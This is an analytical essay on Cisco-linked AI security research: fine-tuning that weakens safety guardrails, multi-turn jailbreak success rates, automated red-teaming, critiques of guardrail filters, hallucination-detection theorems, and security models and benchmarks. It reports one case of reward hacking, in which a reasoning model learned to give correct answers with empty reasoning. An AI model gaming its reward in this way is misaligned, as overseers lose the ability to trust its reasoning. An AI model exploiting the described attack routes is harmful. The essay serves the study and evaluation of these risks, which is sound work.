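Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that safeguards weakened more when the fine-tuning data closely resembled the original safety training data. Measurements of the damage are also unstable. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, got surprisingly different safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

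Deliberate fine-tuning attacks are far more reliable. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that they could make GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small model distilled from R1 comply with harmful requests, so this weakness, at least, was not unique to DeepSeek.

### The case for routine testing

Cisco bases its argument for routine testing on the fine-tuning results. Safety training makes harmful output less likely but leaves the model able to produce it, and later training can unintentionally undo the protection. Cisco therefore recommends that companies test a model during development, after fine-tuning, and continuously once it is in use. It also recommends a separate filter that fine-tuning doesn't affect, since fine-tuning can weaken a guardrail inside the model. According to the R1 assessment, such tests can be cheap.

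The effects that Pandey and colleagues found, though small, still support the need to test, because they show that a developer can't assume either a disaster or no change. The instability that Fraser and colleagues found is a bigger problem for this argument, because it means that a single test after each change may mislead. Testers would have to repeat the measurement, which would cost more.

Companies whose main business isn't selling jailbreak filters give similar advice. Microsoft's security researchers write that safety training reduces harmful output in many real deployments, but that teams should run safety evaluations whenever they adapt a model. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation that tested DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash in October 2026, recommended checking intermediate updates as carefully as major releases, according to InternetUA's *Недоліки відкритості* (2026). The same month, an American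 start-up, Abliteration AI, released a version of V4.1-Flash with weakened restrictions. A user could learn little about that version from Fangcun's findings on the original.

A company also has to choose the right test. In May 2026, Karbasi's Cisco colleagues Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models in *Proprietary Problems*, using both single prompts and conversations in which the attacker adapts to the replies. The attack success rate rose from 2.19% with single prompts to 11.16% in conversations for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. The order of the 15 models by success rate differed between the two tests.

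The gap between the two tests reflects more than persistence. On Amazon's three Nova models, conversations succeeded less often than single prompts, by almost 35 points on Nova Lite. More turns should not make the same attack weaker, so the tests probably differed in content as well as length. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters and system prompts of finished products, so a company's own application could be more or less resistant to attack.

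They also found that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a conversation success rate 44.83 points lower with its reasoning mode on than with it off. This bears on the R1 dispute, since reasoning evidently doesn't always weaken a model's safeguards. A change of settings can also be reason enough to test a model again.

Cisco's commercial testing has moved in the same direction. Its product, AI Defense, offers a standard test, which runs thousands of common attacks in minutes, and an adaptive one. In the adaptive test, customers describe their concerns in plain language, and the software plans attacks on their application and revises them based on the application's replies. In November 2026, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced that Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, would help plan and write these attacks. Customers choose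 the target and the objective but cannot use Mythos freely, and Cisco ties each test to a named operator. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models made better attackers, which is a good reason for the change, but Cisco has not published results that show how much Mythos adds. *Cisco Puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* (Narcisi, 2026) reported that AI Defense had about 400 to 500 customers and that the Mythos version was still "coming soon for select enterprises".

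### Schulhoff's objection

Sander Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, argues that most companies gain nothing from this kind of testing. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a large competition in attacking language models. Every current model can be broken, he writes, so an automated attack will always find something, and the customer learns nothing new from a frightening report. The security company then offers a filter as the solution.

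He thinks the filters don't work either. Vendors usually test them against fixed lists of prompts that people wrote to attack other models, which makes the filters look strong. When he and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic let the attacks adapt, they broke every defence they tried. Filters did not deter people in his live competitions, even when getting through took longer. He says a filter that catches 99% of attacks still leaves an astronomical number of prompts that work.

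Schulhoff argues that none of this matters much for a plain chatbot with no access to private data or other software, because an attacker could get the same harmful text from the underlying model elsewhere. But he accepts that AI developers should test their models. He also tells companies to red-team the systems they deploy and to concentrate on the connection between the model and other software, where an attacker might get the model to send emails or expose customer records.

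He is right that finding a jailbreak is not news, but routine testing can also show whether this month's version of a model is easier to break than last month's, and how much effort it takes. In the fine-tuning study, for example, Llama-2-7B was already known to be breakable in principle, but a company about to deploy the finance version would want to know how much more often it gave harmful replies than the original. The AI Security Institute found that the effort needed also varies greatly between models.

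The number of possible prompts matters less than Schulhoff suggests. If a filter stops a share c of independent attempts, an attacker needs 1/(1 − c) attempts on average to get through, or 100 if the filter stops 99%. Adaptive attackers will need fewer. A service that watches for repeated blocked attempts can suspend an account long before the hundredth, but this isn't possible when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

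Concordia's results are the best direct evidence on filters, because its testers used adaptive attacks rather than the fixed lists that Schulhoff criticises. The added guardrails recovered a substantial part, but not all, of the lost safety. A company can reasonably use a filter to reduce harm, but it should not give a model access to sensitive data on the assumption that the filter will stop every attack. Schulhoff's advice to limit what the model can access is sound whether or not the company uses a filter.

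Both sides have a commercial interest. Schulhoff offers courses and private red-teaming. Cisco sells tests that reveal weaknesses and filters meant to cover them, and the summary of its R1 article ends by recommending third-party guardrails. Neither that article nor the one on fine-tuning reports results from repeating the attacks with Cisco's filter in place.

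## Hallucination detection and Cisco's open security models

Robust Intelligence's testing product looked for hallucinations as well as harmful output. Hallucinations are a different problem because recognising a false statement requires some knowledge of what is true. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), Karbasi, Omar Montasser, John Sous and Grigoris Velegkas asked whether an algorithm could acquire that knowledge from examples. All four gave Yale as their affiliation, so this is academic work and not Cisco's.

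### The setting and the two theorems

The paper treats detection as a game. The game has a domain X of possible statements and a collection of candidate "languages" L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. Both are countable, meaning that their members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each language is a set of statements that represents one way the truth could be. One of the languages, K, contains exactly the correct statements. The detector knows the collection but not which language is K. The language model is represented only by G, the set of everything it outputs, and it hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

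At each step the detector receives one correct statement. An adversary chooses the order and may repeat statements, but every member of K must appear eventually. The detector can also ask finitely many questions about whether a given statement belongs to a given language or to G. It then gives a verdict, d = 1 for "does not hallucinate" and d = 0 for "hallucinates". It succeeds if there is some step t* such that at every later step t

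dₜ = 1 if G ⊆ K, and dₜ = 0 otherwise.

A collection allows detection in the limit if a single detector succeeds for every K in the collection, every G and every order of examples. Karbasi and colleagues proved two theorems about this:

- **Correct examples only.** A countable collection allows detection in the limit if and only if it is identifiable in the limit, meaning that some algorithm can eventually settle on K itself from the same examples.
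- **Labelled errors added.** Every countable collection allows detection in the limit if the examples run through the whole of X, each with a label that marks it as correct or incorrect.

The first theorem is mostly a negative result, because Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that few collections are identifiable. In an identifiable collection, each language L must have a finite "tell-tale" subset, such that no smaller language in the collection both contains that subset and lies inside L.

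The researchers proved the theorem by showing how to turn each kind of algorithm into the other. Given an algorithm that identifies K, a detector can search G for a member that is not in K. The reverse, which is harder, runs a working detector on each candidate language as if it were the model's output. If a candidate lacks part of K, an example it doesn't contain eventually rules it out. A candidate that contains all of K and something more is consistent with every example, but the detector eventually flags it as containing hallucinations. The first candidate on the list to pass both checks is K.

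### A worked example

Let the statements be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The correct set K is either all whole numbers or {1, …, n} for some n, and the model outputs every whole number. The model therefore hallucinates unless K is all whole numbers.

An adversary who knows how the detector works can defeat it as follows:

1. Show the number 1 again and again. If this went on forever, K would be {1}, so a working detector must at some point answer "hallucinates".
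2. Then show 2, 3, 4 and so on. If this went on forever, K would be all whole numbers, so the detector must at some point switch to "does not hallucinate".
3. Suppose it switches at the number m. Repeat m until it switches back, which it must do because K could be {1, …, m}.
4. Continue with m + 1, m + 2 and so on until the next switch, then return to step 3.

If the detector ever stops switching, it has settled on a wrong answer. If it never stops, the examples run through all the whole numbers, and the detector never settles on the right answer, "does not hallucinate". Its questions don't help, because the answers are the same whichever set is K. Angluin's condition gives the same result: the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of them with largest member m also fits inside {1, …, m}.

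With labels, the detector can answer "does not hallucinate" until it receives a number that is labeled "incorrect" and that the model outputs. If K is {1, …, n}, the number n + 1 eventually arrives with that label. Since the model outputs n + 1, this proves that it hallucinates, and the detector can change its answer permanently. If K is all whole numbers, no such error ever arrives and the original answer is correct, although no finite number of examples can confirm it.

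The paper uses a different example, which is wrong, though neither theorem depends on it. It states that no detector exists when the languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But the smallest multiple of i is i itself, so the smallest number shown so far eventually identifies K, and detection is possible.

### What the theorems mean for practical detectors

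Neither theorem gives an error rate. The first rules out a detector that is eventually right for every language in a collection, but a detector that caught 95% of false answers could still exist and would be very useful. The second sets no limit on how long the detector may take and requires examples that eventually include every false statement. The paper leaves open how many labelled errors a reliable detector would need.

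The verdict also covers everything the model outputs, so a single false statement makes "hallucinates" the correct answer. For today's models, that answer is already known without a detector. If the task were to judge one fixed statement, correct examples alone would be enough in the limit, since a detector could call the statement false until it appeared among the examples. That rule would be useless in practice because it would reject every true statement that had not yet appeared. For later work, Karbasi and colleagues suggest the more practical question of whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

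They also conclude that expert-labelled errors are "fundamentally necessary" for detection, but the proof shows only that labelled errors are enough and that correct examples usually are not. Other kinds of feedback might also work, which the paper lists as an open question.

A practical method from the same year gives a different kind of guarantee. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, had a model answer each question 20 times and calculated several scores for how much the answers disagreed. They compared each score with those from a calibration set of questions that the model usually answered correctly:

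q = (1 + calibration questions scoring at least as high) / (1 + all calibration questions).

If 4 of 99 calibration questions score at least as high, q is 5/100, or 0.05. The method reports a hallucination when the q values are low enough, using thresholds that account for the number of scores. With a large enough calibration set, it keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen level with high probability. Li and colleagues found it more consistent than the individual scores across four model families and two question sets.

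The calibration set contains only correctly answered questions. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, because the guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed hallucinations. A model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would look certain, and the method would probably miss the error.

### The Foundation-Sec models

Earlier research suggested that teaching a model new facts during fine-tuning makes it hallucinate more, so Karbasi's group at Cisco relied mainly on an earlier stage of training to give its own model security knowledge (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*). Karbasi is the last-named author of the group's four model reports, which have 11 to 21 authors each. That position often goes to the head of a group, so it does not show which parts of the work were his.

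The earlier stage produced Foundation-Sec-8B, a base model that Cisco released in April 2025. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected more than 4 tebibytes of web pages and filtered them down to 25 gibibytes of security text. The team then continued training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on this text, which came to 5.1 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A later report from the group gives the figure for the same model as 8 billion tokens.

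| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause of a vulnerability | 63.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| Threat intelligence questions | 62.3% | 66.2% | 67.8% |
| CyberMetric (security knowledge) | 84.8% | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| SecBench (security knowledge) | 73.5% | 72.3% | 83.2% |

In the root-cause test, the model reads a description of a vulnerability and identifies the type of weakness behind it. With the extra training, an 8-billion-parameter model matched one almost nine times its size on this test. The training did not improve results on the two broader tests, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.7% to 59.3%.

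Weerawardhena and colleagues turned the base model into a chat model, released in August 2025. A reasoning version followed in January 2026. Yang, Li and colleagues describe its training in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026). They used about two million synthetic examples, then reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that software could check. The model scored 75.3% on the root-cause test, ahead of GPT-5 at 72.8%. But it trailed on threat intelligence questions that need several steps of reasoning, scoring 41.1% against 64.3% for GPT-5 and 50.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

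Yang and colleagues argue that written reasoning lets security staff check how the model reached its answer. But during training, the model learned to give correct answers with empty or meaningless reasoning, because the reward depended only on the answer. The team added a penalty for reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. The penalty makes the model write something substantial, but it doesn't ensure that the answer follows from the reasoning.

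### Safety after domain training

Kassianik and colleagues measured the base model's knowledge but did not test how robustly it behaves. Yang and colleagues state that neither the chat version nor the reasoning version had dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction-tuning, although the reasoning version's training data included some safety examples. They tested the models on HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Cisco had used on DeepSeek R1, and report "strong safety performance" for the reasoning model when it runs with a suitable system prompt and guardrails.

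That condition matters because anyone can download the model and run it without either. Cisco's earlier finding that fine-tuning weakens safety training doesn't apply directly, because the group started from Llama's base model, which had no safety training. Any tendency to refuse had to come from Cisco's later training. The group also had a reason to keep restrictions light, since it lists the strict guardrails of commercial models in its reports as one of the obstacles for security professionals.

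### Antares

Antares, released in August 2026, is a set of three small models that find vulnerable files in a program's source code. Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) trained the models, which have 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each model receives only the description of a type of weakness and read-only access to the code. It can run up to 15 commands to search and read files before it submits a list of the files it identifies as vulnerable.

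The test had 500 tasks from 290 real code repositories. For each task, the researchers combined precision P (the share of submitted files that were vulnerable) and recall R (the share of vulnerable files that the model submitted) into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and then averaged over the tasks. The 3-billion model scored 0.223, close to GPT-5.5 at 0.229 on its highest reasoning setting. The whole test cost less than $1 with Antares and about $141 with GPT-5.5.

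Neither model did well in absolute terms. Antares found 22% of the vulnerable files on average, and 30% of the files it submitted were vulnerable. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.828 in the 20 smallest repositories but below 0.04 in the most complex quarter of the tasks. Allowing more commands may not help much, since GPT-5.5 improved only slightly with 30 and did much worse with 100.

Every task also contained a vulnerability. The benchmark has a second part with repaired code, where the right answer is that nothing is wrong, but Vijay and colleagues did not run it. The results therefore don't show how many false alarms a company could expect when scanning its own code, most of which is presumably sound.

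Cisco released the two smaller models and kept the strongest for internal use. The public 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.209, so users lose little by not having the strongest one. Because the models could also help attackers, Cisco's terms forbid offensive use. The accompanying software works on a read-only copy of the code and scans what the model reads for hidden instructions meant to manipulate it. The report's safety section covers these measures but includes no test of how the models respond to harmful requests.

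### Sec-ACE

On 2 December 2026 Foundation AI released Sec-ACE, a benchmark for AI agents that do security work. Yang and Karbasi (2026), in *Sec-ACE*, announced it under their own names, so its claims are more directly Karbasi's than those in most of Cisco's publications. The benchmark has 1,294 challenges. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has to break a deliberately weak system or solve a puzzle to obtain a hidden string, the flag. Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, gives the number of tasks and the best result in each family:

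| Tasks | Number | Check | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 850 | Exact flag | GPT-6 Cyber, 78.9% |
| Attacks on live systems | 229 | Flag or completed objective | GPT-6 Cyber, 86.9% |
| Investigation of attacks | 37 (325 questions) | Answer key | Claude Opus 5.5, 76.6% |
| Repair of vulnerabilities | 178 | Language model as judge | Claude Fable 5.1, 74.7% |

The repair scores are the least certain, because a language model judges whether each patch fixes the problem. TAP's results showed how far such judgments can differ from people's. Yang and Karbasi also report whether a known exploit still works on the patched code and whether the patch passes the project's own hidden tests. According to Antipov, these extra checks are available for only some tasks. Some models may also have been trained on the answers to the capture-the-flag tasks, which come from competitions held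 between 2023 and 2026, because participants often publish their solutions.

More expensive models did not reliably perform better. The average cost per capture-the-flag task ranged from 6 cents to $3.84 across models, and the cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, solved 63.4% of the tasks, more than the three most expensive models.

Because the code is open, others can repeat the tests, which is a better reason for confidence than the endorsement in Cisco's announcement. In it, Ashish Goel of Stanford calls Cisco "uniquely positioned" to maintain a benchmark independently of model developers, but Cisco develops security models itself, and Goel chairs the department where Karbasi is an adjunct professor.

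Yang and Karbasi write that no model leads every family of tasks and that none of the 28 on the leaderboard solves more than 79% of the capture-the-flag challenges. However, ten of the 28 have no results on offensive tasks, in eight cases because their providers refused such tasks or do not serve them. The 79% figure is therefore based on at most 18 models. The ten missing models hold seven of the eight best defence scores, so one of them might have solved more. The claim that no model leads every family holds whatever the missing scores were, because different models lead in investigation and repair.

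Refusals also affect the scores of models that do have offensive results. 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026) reports that these models refused attacks on live systems to varying degrees. If a refusal counts as a failure, a low score may reflect a model's guardrails rather than its ability. A missing score also doesn't show that a model is harmless, because a jailbreak could get past the refusals that kept it out of the ranking.
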